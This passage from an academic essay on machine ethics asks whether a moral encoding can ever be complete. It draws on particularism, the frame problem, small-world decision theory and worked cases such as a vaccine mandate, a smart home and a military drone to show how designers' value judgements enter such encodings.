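Sarmiento and colleagues describe an agent that has to decide whether making a vaccine compulsory is permissible. At first the conflict is mainly between personal liberty and collective safety. The reasoning changes if a significant part of the population is allergic to the vaccine. In their view it changes radically if most of the allergic people are of the same gender or ethnicity.

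### Four senses of completeness

A *total description* contains every fact about the world. *Some Philosophical Problems from the Standpoint of Artificial Intelligence* (McCarthy and Hayes, 1969), a founding paper of logic-based AI, defines a situation as the complete state of the universe at an instant. McCarthy and Hayes add that the universe is too large for us ever to describe one completely. A total description could also be unusable. A description of the world as interacting particles could be true, but nobody could use it to express that John is at home. McCarthy and Hayes call such a description *metaphysically adequate*. They call a description *epistemologically adequate* if a person or machine can use it in practice to express the facts they have. A total description of the vaccine decision would include the allergies, but the program would still have to find them.

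In causal inference, a set of variables is *causally sufficient* if it includes every common cause of any two of its members. (Wright uses "causal sufficiency" for something else in his NESS test.) The condition matters because an omitted common cause can make two variables rise and fall together although neither affects the other. Suppose a model contains the mandate, the share of people vaccinated, infections and severe reactions. If doctors exempt allergic patients, the allergies affect both the share vaccinated and the number of reactions, so a causally sufficient model must include them. If there are no exemptions and everyone complies, the allergies affect only the reactions and can be left out. The ethnic make-up of the allergic group can also be left out, as long as it affects the other variables only through the allergies. Yet Sarmiento and colleagues expect this detail to change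 the question most. A causally sufficient model could predict infections and reactions correctly and still omit the reason many people would call the mandate unjust.

*Moral completeness* means including every morally relevant factor. The allergies are relevant under almost any moral theory, since they affect who gets hurt, but the relevance of the group's make-up depends on the theory. A utilitarian who counts every reaction equally cares about it only if it has further effects, such as a community losing its trust in doctors. Someone who thinks a state must not impose a policy's risks on one ethnic group considers it relevant in itself. A designer therefore can't list the relevant factors before choosing a moral principle.

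*Verdict stability* means that no further true detail would change the verdict. This is what a designer usually wants from an exhaustive encoding, and it requires less than moral completeness. Sore arms, for example, count against a mandate but are unlikely to change the verdict. Stability depends on the world as well as on the encoding, so nobody can confirm it by reading the encoding alone. An encoding that never mentions allergies may be stable in a country where nobody is allergic and unstable in one where a tenth of the population is. Adding one more detail without changing the verdict doesn't prove stability either, because verdicts can alternate as details are added, as Halpern proved for causation. A mandate might be permissible when the encoding covers only liberty and safety, impermissible once it includes the allergies, and permissible again once it includes an exemption for anyone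 with a medical certificate.

| Sense | Must the encoding include the allergies? | Must it include the group's make-up? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Total description | yes | yes |
| Causal sufficiency | only if they affect at least two modelled variables | not if it acts only through the allergies |
| Moral completeness | yes | depends on the moral theory |
| Verdict stability | only if they would change the verdict | only if it would change the verdict |

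A designer who encodes a single decision needs stability only in that case, but a program that applies the same variables and values to many cases needs it in all of them, including cases nobody foresaw. This broader requirement is close to what Nallur calls ethical completeness.

### An argument from particularism

Moral philosophers have argued about a similar ambition for decades. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (2016) explains, *generalists* think that morality is best understood in terms of principles, and *particularists* deny it. Their dispute is about morality, not machines, but particularist ideas supply an argument against complete encodings:

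1. Any fact can make a moral difference in some context.
2. Nobody can list all the possible contexts.
3. So no finite encoding can guarantee the right verdict.

The main support for the claim that any fact can matter is *holism about reasons*, which the philosopher Jonathan Dancy developed. According to PhilPapers' *Moral particularism*, Dancy holds that a reason in one case may be no reason in another, or may even count on the other side. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example that a remark's being funny is often a reason to make it. A receptive audience is an *enabler*, which allows the humour to be a reason without being one itself. If the remark is also offensive, that may be a *disabler*, which stops the humour from counting as a reason at all rather than outweighing it. Other facts only strengthen or weaken a reason. For example, the humour counts for more if the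 joke would relieve an overly sombre mood.

The vaccine decision has the same structure. Treating everybody alike usually counts in favour of a rule, but when some people are allergic, it may be what is wrong with the rule.

HERA cannot represent this directly, because it gives each consequence a single utility regardless of the other facts. A designer could instead assign a value to every combination of facts, but even 20 true-or-false variables have 1,048,576 combinations.

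Holism does not quite establish the premise, however. It is only the claim that any fact that is a reason in one case could behave differently in another, so it allows that some facts never matter to anything. It also allows that some considerations count the same way in every actual case, since it requires only that they could count differently. A particularist who wants the stronger premise needs a separate argument that nothing can be ruled out as an enabler or disabler.

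### Whether some reasons never change

One of generalists' two main replies to holism is that Dancy's examples concern the wrong kind of reason. Crisp (2007), in *Ethics without reasons?*, objects that they are not *ultimate* reasons, and that it is hard not to see some ultimate reasons as invariant. For instance, causing suffering to a non-rational being always seems to count against an action. On this view, the ethnicity of the allergic people matters because it makes the burden unfair, so it is not itself an ultimate reason against the mandate. Unfairness, however, may always count against a policy. In Cullity and Holton (2002), *Particularism and Moral Theory*, Cullity discusses an intermediate position, *weak particularism*, which holds that some considerations vary in the direction they count and others don't.

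The other reply is to include the enablers and disablers in the reason itself. "The remark is funny" may count for or against, but "the remark is funny, inoffensive and welcome" could always count in favour. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports the worry that reasons so detailed may seldom recur. If so, they would also be poor building blocks for a program meant to handle new cases.

A short list of ultimate factors is more promising for a designer, but someone must still decide whether each factor is present. If the encoding has a variable for "unfair burden", someone must decide whether a given burden is unfair, and that depends on the details the short list was supposed to make unnecessary. The flags for "serious harm" and "deliberate lie" in Drechsler and Plump's reasoner have the same weakness. Dancy would not accept even the short list, since he thinks that almost all evaluative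 features, including justice, can vary in how they count from case to case.

### Whether the exceptions follow a pattern

The claim that nobody can list all the contexts is easier to believe. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism* notes that exceptions to principles are common and exceptions to the exceptions are not unusual. For example, lying is wrong, but not in a game of bluff, unless perhaps one player has not understood that it is a game.

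But a set of cases can be impossible to list and still follow a finite rule. Nobody can list all the sentences of English, yet a finite grammar may well cover them. The conclusion follows only if the contexts also have no finite pattern, and holism does not show this. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Kant arguably held that someone's happiness counts in favour of an action when the happiness and the way of getting it are consistent with the categorical imperative, and otherwise counts for nothing. On this view, a single principle governs both the reason and its disabler.

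The philosophers Sean McKeever and Michael Ridge go further and argue that there must be a pattern. They start from practical wisdom, a very good judge's ability to reach the right verdict in a wide range of new cases. They argue that nobody could have this ability unless only a finite number of considerations could be reasons, and a finite number of enablers and disablers affected them in regular ways. Ordinary moral knowledge requires only *default principles*, on which a certain feature gives a reason, other things being equal. Full practical wisdom would require the complete set of exceptions, and adding these to the defaults would turn them into principles without exceptions. If they are right, an encoding could replace the table of a million combinations with a few dozen factors, each with its "unless" clauses.

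Critics reply that this assumes too much wisdom. A moral skill can be wide-ranging and still fail in entirely new circumstances, and explaining such a skill does not require a complete set of principles. Holton's position, *principled particularism*, would also disappoint a designer, because it holds that some principle explains each moral truth but no finite set of principles explains them all.

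McKeever and Ridge's argument depends on how far the best human judges can be trusted in unfamiliar cases, which is partly an empirical question. Even if the argument succeeds, it proves only that a finite set of factors exists, and a designer needs those factors written down.

### Giving up the guarantee

Many philosophers sympathetic to particularism accept moral generalisations that have exceptions. Mark Lance and Margaret Little suggest that "lying is wrong" means that lying is wrong under privileged or normal conditions. Dancy has proposed that pain is bad by default, so that we need a further explanation only when it isn't bad. Holton suggests that moral principles contain a hidden clause, "that's it", meaning that no other moral principle supersedes this one, given the facts. On his view, if an action is a lie and that's it, then it is wrong.

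Such principles suit programs that draw provisional conclusions and withdraw them later. But a program can apply Holton's version only if it has established that nothing else in the case supersedes the principle, so the problem of completeness remains, now in one clause of the rule instead of in the description of the case.

Giving up principles altogether would not help a designer either. Selim Berker, a critic of particularism, points out that particularists also deny that any finite formula turns the reasons in a case into a verdict. He argues that without such a formula it is hard to explain what "counts in favour" means. Whether or not this refutes particularism, a program needs some way to get from reasons to a verdict. HERA uses a crude formula, the sum of utilities.

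In *Beyond Ethical Alignment*, Galatolo, Rappuoli and colleagues (2025) propose a way for large language models to help people deliberate about moral problems. Their design accommodates the particularist's point that no precept such as "do not lie" seems valid everywhere. The model starts from abstract values such as loyalty or fairness and works out what each requires in the situation. They write this as ψ(q, v) = p, where q is the description of the situation, v a value and p the resulting precept, though some values may yield no precept in a given case. The model then checks the likely consequences of each action against the precepts. When Galatolo and colleagues tested popular open models, the results varied considerably, and the models had persistent trouble with *abductive* reasoning, which means inferring a plausible hypothesis instead of a strict conclusion. The designer doesn't have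 to list contexts in advance, but nothing guarantees that the model derives the right precept.

According to the particularist argument, users of a general scheme cannot be sure in advance that its variables are enough for a given case. This does not show that any particular encoding gives the wrong verdict, or that a single case has infinitely many relevant features. Three well-chosen variables might still be enough for one country's vaccine decision.

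### Moral supervenience

Almost everyone in this debate accepts *moral supervenience*, the view that there can be no moral difference without some non-moral difference. If two countries were alike in every non-moral respect, a vaccine mandate could not be permissible in one and impermissible in the other. A total description would therefore determine the verdict, even if particularism is true.

Supervenience guarantees that some function maps total descriptions to verdicts, but not that anyone can write that function in a shorter form. Both sides agree that such functions are not moral principles, because their conditions may contain a great deal of irrelevant information and an enormous number of alternatives, and because they don't explain anything. For example, "Any mandate in a world exactly like this one is wrong" may be a necessary truth, but nobody could apply it to a second case.

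Supervenience gives designers a way to detect omissions. If two cases have the same encoding and we are sure that they deserve different verdicts, then the encoding is missing a non-moral fact that matters. Suppose two mandates have the same encoding, but people accept the first and reject the second. Either the encoding omits something, such as who the allergic people are, or the people are being inconsistent. We cannot tell from supervenience alone which is true or what the missing fact is.

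### The frame and qualification problems

AI researchers met similar difficulties when they tried to describe ordinary actions in logic. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem* gives an example. A program has one rule for how painting changes an object's colour and another for how moving changes its position. An object is red and in the house. The program paints it blue and then moves it to the garden. It can deduce that the object is in the garden but not that it is blue, because it has no rule that moving an object leaves its colour unchanged.

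The designer can add a rule for each property that an action doesn't change, but most actions leave most properties unchanged. With M actions and N properties, this takes almost M × N extra rules, or nearly 6,000 for 30 actions and 200 properties. McCarthy and Hayes encountered this difficulty, called the *frame problem*, when they had to state that a person who has a telephone still has it after looking up a number.

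The usual solution is a default rule that nothing changes unless there is evidence that it does. Classical logic cannot express this rule, because adding information never removes a conclusion, so researchers developed logics in which new information can. The technical problem is now more or less solved. Structural equations avoid it differently, because an intervention changes only the variable it sets and the variables that depend on it, directly or indirectly.

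The *qualification problem*, as researchers later named it, concerns the conditions under which an action works at all. In another of McCarthy and Hayes's examples, a person looks up a number, dials it and gets into conversation. They list seven things that could prevent this:

- the page is missing from the telephone book
- the caller is blind
- someone has inked out the number
- the telephone company made a mistake in the entry
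- the other person got a telephone only recently
- the telephone system is out of order
- the other person is suddenly incapacitated

A designer can add a condition to exclude each of these, but someone can always think of more. McCarthy and Hayes proposed an operator for "normally". If dialling normally leads to a conversation and nothing in the program's information implies otherwise, the program may conclude that it probably will. They warned that the idea was very tentative and might prove useless.

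A vaccine mandate raises similar problems. It normally increases the number of people vaccinated, but not if supplies run out, a court suspends it or people buy forged certificates. The exceptions to moral rules are also open-ended, but a program that overlooks one may never get evidence of its mistake, whereas someone who wrongly predicts the result of a telephone call finds out by dialling.

### The problem of relevance

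Philosophers saw a wider problem behind the technical one, which is how to decide what is relevant. When a robot takes a teacup from a cupboard, it has to update its beliefs. The cup has moved and the teapot has not, but if there was a spoon in the cup, the spoon has moved too. The robot cannot check every belief after every movement, so it should check only the relevant ones, and which ones are relevant depends on its task. It matters that the cup can now be filled if the robot is making tea, but the newly exposed shelf matters more if it is cleaning the cupboard.

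Jerry Fodor, a philosopher of mind, argued that anything could turn out to be relevant and that we cannot set limits beforehand. His argument gives the particularist's first premise the support it lacked, although he was writing about belief, not ethics. Hubert Dreyfus, a critic of early AI, argued that rules for recognising the context lead to a regress. A program has to recognise a context by its relevant features, but it can pick those out only if it has already placed them in a broader context.

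One response is that people also overlook consequences and manage well enough, so a program may restrict its attention as they do. Fodor answered that this does not settle which consequences the program should ignore. For chess and other narrow domains, people have decided that in advance. A designer who encodes a moral case decides it by hand, so the designer has to solve the problem instead of the program.

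Horgan and Timmons (2009), in *What does the frame problem tell us about moral normativity?*, argue that the frame problem supports the view that exceptionless general principles cannot fully capture morality, and that people do not need such principles to master it. The second claim seems more secure, because how people judge is weak evidence about whether rules exist. People can recognise an ungrammatical sentence without being able to state the rule it breaks. But if people master morality without complete principles, a designer can't expect to get them by asking people with good moral judgement how they judge.

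### Treating what is missing as false

Many programs handle missing information with the *closed-world assumption*, which the computer scientist Raymond Reiter set out in 1978. They treat a basic fact as false if it is neither stated nor derivable from what is stated. We read timetables this way, inferring that there is no 3:15 train if none is listed. The answer set programs that Berreby, Sarmiento and their colleagues use have a similar default.

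The assumption is sensible for a timetable because someone has taken care to list every train. It is riskier for an ethical case. If nobody has entered the allergies, the program treats the number of allergic people as zero rather than unknown. Without the assumption, it could report that the information is missing, but it would often be unable to reach a verdict, since something is always unknown.

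### Small worlds

Decision theorists face the same choice in another form. In Leonard Savage's standard theory, a decision-maker lists the possible states of the world and the consequence of each option in each state, assigns probabilities to the states and utilities to the consequences, and chooses the option with the highest expected utility. In *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954), Savage used the proverb "Look before you leap" for this approach and "You can cross that bridge when you come to it" for the opposing view. His son quotes the passage in *The Axiomatic Fallacy Fallacy* (2020), an essay that answers critics of the approach.

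The economist Ken Binmore explains in *Making decisions in large worlds* that a *small world* is one in which people can always consider the possible consequences of a decision before making it. In a large world, which Savage called a *grand world*, some consequences cannot be worked out in advance. Binmore (2017), in *On the Foundations of Decision Theory*, stresses that Savage thought it "preposterous" and "utterly ridiculous" to apply his decision theory outside a small world, although many of his followers do so.

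A vaccine decision with made-up numbers shows the danger. A designer values the outcome of a mandate at 10 and that of a voluntary scheme at 5, so the program chooses the mandate. A finer description splits the mandate's outcome in two: a 90% chance that few people are allergic, valued at 10, and a 10% chance that many are, valued at −60. The mandate's expected value is then 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 60 = 3, so the program chooses the voluntary scheme. The coarse description would have given the same answer if the designer had entered 3 instead of 10, but only someone who had already thought of the allergies would have known to enter 3.

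Meaningness' *The probability of green cheese*, part of a web book on the limits of formal reasoning, compares small worlds to the closed-world assumption, since in both people pretend that their list is complete. It also describes the sensible precaution of adding an entry for "something else happens" and estimating its probability. This only partly helps an ethical encoding, because the entry also needs a utility, and it is hard to say how good or bad an unknown outcome is.

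Another approach is to expect revision. According to *The Probabilistic Foundations of Rational Learning* (2017), a learner in a large world does not anticipate everything that might be relevant, and some models address this by keeping the learning procedure open to changes in its concepts. An ethical encoding would then have to allow new variables, such as one for allergies, to be added later, as well as adjustments to the numbers on its original variables.

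### Choosing what to include

In *Embedded ethics*, Bonnemains, Saurel and Tessier (2018) accept from the start that their encodings are partial. They write that a set of facts describing a situation "cannot be exhaustive", because neither humans nor robots are omniscient. Not all facts are relevant either, so someone has to select those that matter, or that people think matter. They regard this selection as one of several places where a designer's biases can enter. Citing Reiter's assumption, they compute only the consequences for the agent and for the people and goods that the dilemma concerns. They also concede that their preference for saving five people over one might change if they knew more about who the people were.

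Their system selects only facts whose values the agent's decision changes. This is a reasonable way to keep a model small, and it works for the trolley cases, where the decision determines who is alive at the end. It would fail in the vaccine case. The system would include severe reactions, because a mandate changes how many people have them, but it would leave out who is allergic and what ethnicity they are, because a mandate changes neither. Enablers and disablers are often background conditions like these that the decision does not change.

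Kanwal, Tran and Mineault (2026), in *Bounded Morality*, treat selection as a problem of limited resources. They represent the full moral situation as a graph whose nodes are the entities that matter and whose links show which of them directly influence which. An agent works with a simplified graph that merges some of the nodes. Its *breadth* b is the number of nodes plus the number of links in the simplified graph. Its *depth* H is the number of steps ahead for which it works out the consequences. They assume that the cost of reasoning is

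cost = αb + βbH^p

where α and β are positive and p is at least 1. The first term is the cost of representing the situation and the second is the cost of simulating it. An agent with a budget B can therefore look ahead only as far as

H^p ≤ B/(βb) − α/β

If α, β and p are all 1 and the budget is 120, an agent with a breadth of 10 can look 11 steps ahead. With a breadth of 20 it can look 5 steps ahead, and with 40 only 2.

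The trade-off follows from the formula, so it is only as reliable as the formula. Kanwal and colleagues give simple arguments that the computation required must grow at least in proportion to breadth, and that the computation for simulation must grow at least in proportion to breadth times depth. They chose the rest of the formula because it is easy to work with. Real planning can take far more computation, since the agent may have to compare exponentially many sequences of actions.

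The example is a moderator on a social network with five users: two extremists, two moderates and a connector. Polarisation spreads along the links between users, and sanctions cause resentment that fades slowly. The moderator can sanction either the extremists alone or both the extremists and the connector. Higher values, those closer to zero, are better.

| Steps considered | Extremists only | Extremists and connector | Moderator's choice |
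| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | −0.297 | −0.088 | sanction all three |
| 10 | −0.581 | −0.715 | extremists only |
| no limit | −0.634 | −0.955 | extremists only |

A moderator that looks only two steps ahead misses the backlash and chooses wrongly. Its *regret* (the value lost compared with the best choice) is about 0.32. Limited breadth can do the same damage. If the graph merges the two extremists and the connector into one node, the moderator cannot sanction the extremists without also sanctioning the connector, however far ahead it looks.

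Kanwal and colleagues also suggest that ethical theories are different ways of allocating the budget. Utilitarianism uses it for breadth, while contractualism, which asks whether each person affected could reasonably object, uses it for depth on a few people. They call these descriptions caricatures. The scheme also assumes that all the theories approximate one sum of welfare. A Kantian would reject this, since for a Kantian the ban on using people is not an approximation of anything else.

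If the encoding of the vaccine decision merges the whole population into one node, the program can choose only between a mandate for everybody and a mandate for nobody. Separate nodes for allergic and non-allergic people would let it exempt those with allergies. An omission of this kind removes an option before the program makes any comparison, so better values or longer forecasts will not restore it.

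The theory is less useful for deciding when to stop adding nodes. Regret measures the distance from an ideal agent that represents every morally relevant entity and reasons exhaustively about them. In the example, Kanwal and colleagues know what that agent would do because they wrote down all five users and the links between them. A designer with a real case has no such graph, and someone who did would need the simplified version only to save computing time. The designer can only calculate the regret of a smaller encoding relative to a larger one, which is also a selection of the entities in the case.

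## How value judgements enter through the encoding

Selecting the entities in a case is already partly a moral decision, and the designer has more of them to make afterwards. Value judgements can enter an encoding at five points:

1. which facts and options it lists
2. how it sorts people into categories
3. which variable carries a cost
4. how it ranks goods and adds them up
5. what it treats as normal

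A designer can easily make a value judgement at each of these points without noticing. If the designer makes the judgement knowingly and would defend it, it is not an unintended bias. Bonnemains and colleagues discuss several of these points in a review of their own system, and say that some of its biases may reflect how people in a given society usually see things.

### Facts and options

People choose and calibrate sensors and decide how to interpret the readings, so facts that come from sensors can look more neutral than they are. Bonnemains and colleagues add that people collect data for a purpose, and that this purpose tends to narrow their attention to facts that confirm it.

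In 2018 an Uber self-driving test car killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a dimly lit road in Arizona. The software repeatedly misclassified her, and the distracted safety driver did not brake in time. *Designing Accountable Systems* (Kacianka and Pretschner, 2021) describes the argument that followed. The police first blamed Herzberg, because it was illegal to cross there. Then the safety driver got the blame. Volvo, which had made the chassis, pointed out that Uber had switched off its collision avoidance system. Others criticised Uber for putting only one person in the car, or criticised the road layout for favouring cars over pedestrians.

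Kacianka and Pretschner's causal model of the crash has variables for Uber, Volvo, the safety driver, the software, the emergency brake, the car's trajectory and the collision. In one version, the car misses Herzberg if the software, the brake or the driver changes its course. If none of them does, Uber, Volvo and the driver are each a but-for cause of the collision. The road layout and the decision to send only one person cannot be causes, because no variable represents them. The model is a deliberately simple illustration, but an investigator who relied on it would have cleared the road's planners before looking at any evidence. Kacianka and Pretschner warn that a causal model may be biased, so that "social attributions can leak into the model".

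An encoding can also leave out options. To get people out of Dennis and Fisher's smart home at night, the house has to both turn on the lights and attempt an evacuation. Their formal definition allows exactly one action per option, so taken literally, it leaves the house with no option that gets anyone out, whatever values the designer assigns. Dennis and Fisher explain that their program did consider both actions together, so this is only a slip in the definition. But a program that followed the definition would never have evaluated the rescue.

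### Categories of people

The Moral Machine is an MIT website that presents variations on the trolley problem in which a self-driving car cannot avoid an accident. Visitors choose whom the car should hit. The people in its scenarios are young or old, athletic or obese, law-abiding or not. Bonnemains and colleagues object that visitors end up choosing on the basis of an "obviously biased categorization". Visitors who think a person's build is irrelevant still have to answer questions that present it as a possible reason for letting that person die.

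Some categories have a legitimate use. In the version of the bridge case that Bonnemains and colleagues discuss, the person on the bridge is a fat man because only someone heavy enough can stop the trolley, so his weight is causally relevant. In an unavoidable car accident, a pedestrian's build probably has little effect on the outcome, so mentioning it mainly affects the visitor's sympathies.

Bonnemains and colleagues assume that every human life is equal to every other. They call this a strong assumption and say they make it to avoid further ethical questions about comparing lives. Many people would endorse this value judgement, but an encoding that removes all differences between people cannot represent an unfair burden on one group, as the vaccine encoding that omitted ethnicity showed. Bonnemains and colleagues still sort facts into those about humans and those about goods, and their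 fact "humans harmed" covers anything from one minor injury to many deaths.

### The house that would not evacuate

Dennis and Fisher explain the smart home's refusal to evacuate by the ban on harmful means, since the lights being on had a utility of −1 and led to safety, worth +10. Their printed listing, a simplified version of the original model, in fact fails more conditions than that one. It also leaves several things out:

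- It gives no utilities for the two actions, for people being able to see or for people leaving the house.
- It mentions daylight in an equation but never declares it as a variable.
- It lists danger in the house as a consequence but gives no equation for it, although the definition requires one. The fire appears in no equation at all.
- It does not list safety as an intended consequence. The house intends people to leave when it attempts an evacuation, and intends the lights to be on when it turns them on.

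The natural way to fill the gaps is to set the missing utilities to 0, assume that it is dark and let the fire make the house dangerous. The plan to turn on the lights and evacuate then does as follows under the five conditions of double effect:

1. Neither action has negative utility, so the plan passes.
2. The lights being on is an intended consequence with a utility of −1, so the plan fails.
3. No intended consequence has positive utility, so the plan fails.
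4. If we keep the plan but set the lights to off, nobody can see, so nobody leaves and nobody is safe. Something bad is therefore a but-for cause of something good, and the plan fails.
5. The total is 10 − 1 = 9, so the plan passes.

(Dennis and Fisher state condition 2 in words as "greater than or equal to zero", but their formula requires more than zero. Under the formula, people leaving the house would fail the condition as well. The check above follows the words.)

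Condition 3 fails only because the listing is simplified, and adding safety to the intended consequences fixes it. The other two failures come from the −1 assigned to the lights. Suppose we move the −1 to a new variable, "electricity used", which depends on the lights and affects nothing else.

| Condition | Printed listing | Safety also intended | Cost moved as well |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Action not bad | pass | pass | pass |
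| 2. No bad consequence intended | fail | fail | pass |
| 3. Some good consequence intended | fail | pass | pass |
| 4. No bad means to a good end | fail | fail | pass |
| 5. Positive total | pass (9) | pass (9) | pass (9) |
| Verdict | forbidden | forbidden | permitted |

The total is 9 in every column. The cost of the electricity is the same and so is everything that happens in the house.

Before the cost is moved, the house has no permissible option at night. Turning on the lights alone totals −1, while attempting an evacuation in the dark and doing nothing both total 0, so all three fail condition 5. By day, the house can evacuate without the lights, and the program permits this once safety is an intended consequence, so a designer who tested the model only in daylight would have found nothing wrong.

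The lights are still a bad means at a utility of −0.001, and the plan becomes permissible only when that utility reaches exactly 0. Nallur says that programming one robot's utility functions by hand makes its sense of ethics "extremely fragile". Here the fragility comes more from the sign and position of a number than from its size.

The repair also involves a value judgement. An electrician might say that the lights are on because the house is using electricity. If the modeller puts "electricity used" between the switch and the lights, it becomes a means to safety and the program forbids the rescue again. The same repair can make a real harm permissible. In the bridge case, a modeller could give the collision with the onlooker a utility of 0 and attach the −1 to the onlooker's death, as a separate consequence of the collision. The death saves nobody, so the five conditions would permit the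 push. A designer who wants to move the negative utility of using electricity, but not that of a death, needs a reason from outside the formal conditions. The obvious reason is that the electricity is trivial, but condition 4 has no threshold for trivial harms.

Some researchers in machine ethics hope to avoid such problems by asking the people affected for their values and getting them to approve the encoding, which would make the system correct by construction. Dennis and Fisher present the smart home as a counterexample. Each part of its model looks reasonable: electricity costs something, safety is worth far more, and a program should not use harm as a means. Yet Dennis and Fisher, who built the model, did not foresee the refusal, because they had not fully grasped the conditions of the doctrine. They think many people without training in the logical consequences of such systems would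 also miss it, even if someone translated the equations into plain English. People can therefore approve every part of an encoding without approving the verdicts it produces. They also cannot always approve the values in advance, since a system might learn its users' values over time.

### Two ways to add up harm

Bonnemains and colleagues test their system on a case of their own. In a war, an automated launcher is set to fire on an ammunition factory of great strategic value, and an allied drone is on its way to destroy the launcher. Before it gets there, a missile is fired at a supply shed close to civilians. The drone can interpose itself, which saves the civilians but destroys the drone and leaves the launcher free to attack the factory. Or it can pursue its goal and let the missile hit the shed. The encoding has four facts, each with two possible values:

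| Fact | If the drone interposes itself | If the drone pursues its goal |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Humans | safe | harmed |
| Drone | destroyed | undamaged |
| Goal (destroying the launcher) | not reached | reached |
| Factory | threatened | undamaged |

The values "reached" and "not reached" are not quite enough to describe what happens to the drone's goal. Bonnemains and colleagues note that a destroyed drone can never reach its goal, so "compromised" would describe that result better than "not reached". The case also includes no way for the drone to warn the civilians.

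Their utilitarian principle cannot decide the case unless it can compare humans with goods. They therefore rank humans above goods, and count the drone, the goal and the factory as goods. Interposing is then acceptable and pursuing the goal is not. They concede that this ranking is questionable because it ignores magnitude, so a slight injury to one civilian outweighs the loss of any number of factories. Counting the factory as goods can also hide harm to people, because if soldiers later die for lack of ammunition, the encoding still records only a loss of goods.

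Bonnemains and colleagues' version of double effect has three rules: the decision must not be bad in itself, no bad fact may be a means to a good one, and the bad facts must be proportionate to the good ones. They assume that both decisions are good in themselves. Interposing the drone then breaks the rule about means, because they treat its destruction as the way the civilians stay safe. As in the smart home, the loss of equipment rules out a rescue. Here it isn't clear that the loss is a means, since the civilians would be just as safe if the drone stopped the missile and survived. Bonnemains and colleagues are uneasy about the result, and ask whether we shouldn't expect a machine to sacrifice itself when a human life is at stake.

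If the drone pursues its goal, the harm to humans is not a means to anything, so the verdict depends on proportionality. The system compares facts in pairs. One fact is proportionate to another if it is less important or about as important. The designers assume that harm to humans is proportionate to keeping the factory undamaged but not to keeping the drone undamaged. (This fits awkwardly with their other ranking, which puts humans above goods without exception.) They also need a way to get from pairs of facts to whole sets, and they offer two aggregation rules:

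- *Each-for-one*: every bad fact must be proportionate to at least one good fact.
- *One-for-each*: for every good fact, at least one bad fact must be proportionate to it.

The only bad fact is that humans are harmed. The good facts are that the drone is undamaged, the goal is reached and the factory is undamaged. Each-for-one requires the harm to be proportionate to at least one good fact, and the undamaged factory is important enough to meet this requirement. One-for-each requires the harm to be proportionate to all of the good facts, and this requirement is not met because the undamaged drone is not important enough.

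| Principle | Interpose | Pursue goal |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Utilitarian, no ranking of humans and goods | undetermined | undetermined |
| Utilitarian, humans above goods | acceptable | unacceptable |
| Deontological (is the decision bad in itself?) | acceptable | acceptable |
| Double effect, each-for-one | unacceptable | acceptable |
| Double effect, one-for-each | unacceptable | unacceptable |

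With each-for-one, the drone may let the missile hit the shed. With one-for-each, it has no acceptable option.

A designer cannot avoid the problem by always using one-for-each as the more cautious rule. In the bridge case, Bonnemains and colleagues add the fact that the agent becomes a murderer, and assume that this is not proportionate to saving five people, although the one death is. Each-for-one finds the bad facts disproportionate. One-for-each finds them proportionate, because the death alone satisfies it and it then ignores the murder. (Their system forbids the push under the other two rules anyway.)

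Both rules have consequences that few people would accept if they saw them written out. Under each-for-one, a single good fact can justify any number of bad ones, so harm to ten separate groups of civilians could be proportionate to saving the same factory. Under one-for-each, an extra benefit can make an action worse. The harm would be proportionate if saving the factory were the only good result, but it becomes disproportionate because the drone also survives.

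### What counts as normal

Moral judgements can also affect what a program counts as a cause. The normality ordering determines which alternatives the program may consider when it looks for a cause. In *Graded Causation and Defaults*, Halpern and Hitchcock (2013) list four kinds of norm that can shape this ordering: what usually happens, what is morally right, what an institution's policies require, and how an organ or a machine is supposed to work. People easily mistake one kind for another. In the paper's example, left-handed students less than a century ago often had to learn to write with their right hands, as if what most people do were what everyone should do. A designer who estimates normality from frequencies and then uses it to assign blame could repeat that mistake.

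Leaving norms out has its own problems. In another of Halpern and Hitchcock's examples, Billy is in a hospital with 100 doctors. The doctor assigned to him forgets his medicine, and he is still ill the next day. Any of the 100 could have treated him, so without norms all 100 omissions are causes of his illness. Halpern and Hitchcock rank the situations from most to least normal: the assigned doctor treats Billy (rank 1), nobody does (rank 2), or a different doctor does (rank 3). What actually happened has rank 2, and the test for causes may use only situations that are at least as normal, so the assigned doctor's omission is a cause and the other 99 are not. But a designer who thinks that any doctor should help a neglected patient might give treatment by a different doctor a rank of 2, which would make all 100 omissions causes again.

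The program counts the omission as a cause partly because the doctor ought to have treated Billy, and then assigns blame to the doctor because the omission was a cause. This is not circular if the norm is settled independently of the verdict. Here the duty comes from the hospital's assignments, and the program still has to establish that treatment would have worked. If Billy would have stayed ill anyway, the doctor neglected a duty but did not cause the illness. The reasoning does become circular if the designer ranks an alternative as more normal because they already blame the person, since the program then returns the designer's own opinion. A less obvious risk is double counting, in which the same breach of duty helps to make an act a cause and then also increases the blame.

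Knobe and Fraser suggest in *Causal judgment and moral judgment* that people may in fact first decide that an act was wrong and then conclude from this that it caused various outcomes. Halpern and Hitchcock describe an experiment by Knobe and Fraser in which a department lets administrative assistants take pens but forbids professors to. Participants were more likely to treat a professor who took a pen as a cause than an assistant who did the same. In another study, people with different moral views on abortion also disagreed about how abnormal it is to take insufficient care of a fetus, which can lead them to different judgements about what caused a miscarriage.

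Psychologists and philosophers disagree about why this happens. Hitchcock and Knobe (2009), in *Cause and Norm*, argue that people judge causes by considering alternatives, and that norms affect which alternatives seem relevant. Others think that "cause" sometimes just means "is responsible for". A third explanation is that people want to blame whoever broke a rule and exaggerate that person's causal role to justify the blame.

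Güver and Kneer (2025), in *Causation, Norms, and Cognitive Bias*, tested these explanations in five experiments with 2,688 participants. In their main story, Mark is smoking at a music festival when Lauren, who runs the stage effects, launches coloured powder over the crowd. Neither knows that the powder can burn. His cigarette ignites it, injuring several people. In one version, the festival has no rule about smoking. In the others, Mark breaks a ban on smoking, a dress code, or a request that everyone wear a green cap to help set a world record. Participants rated how strongly they agreed that Mark caused the injuries. The table gives the effect of each broken rule in standard deviations, first when separate groups read the different versions and then when each participant compared a version with the no-rule one.

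| Rule Mark broke | Separate groups | Side by side |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No smoking | 1.01 | 0.70 |
| Dress code | 0.63 | 0.09 |
| Green cap | 0.45 | 0.04 |

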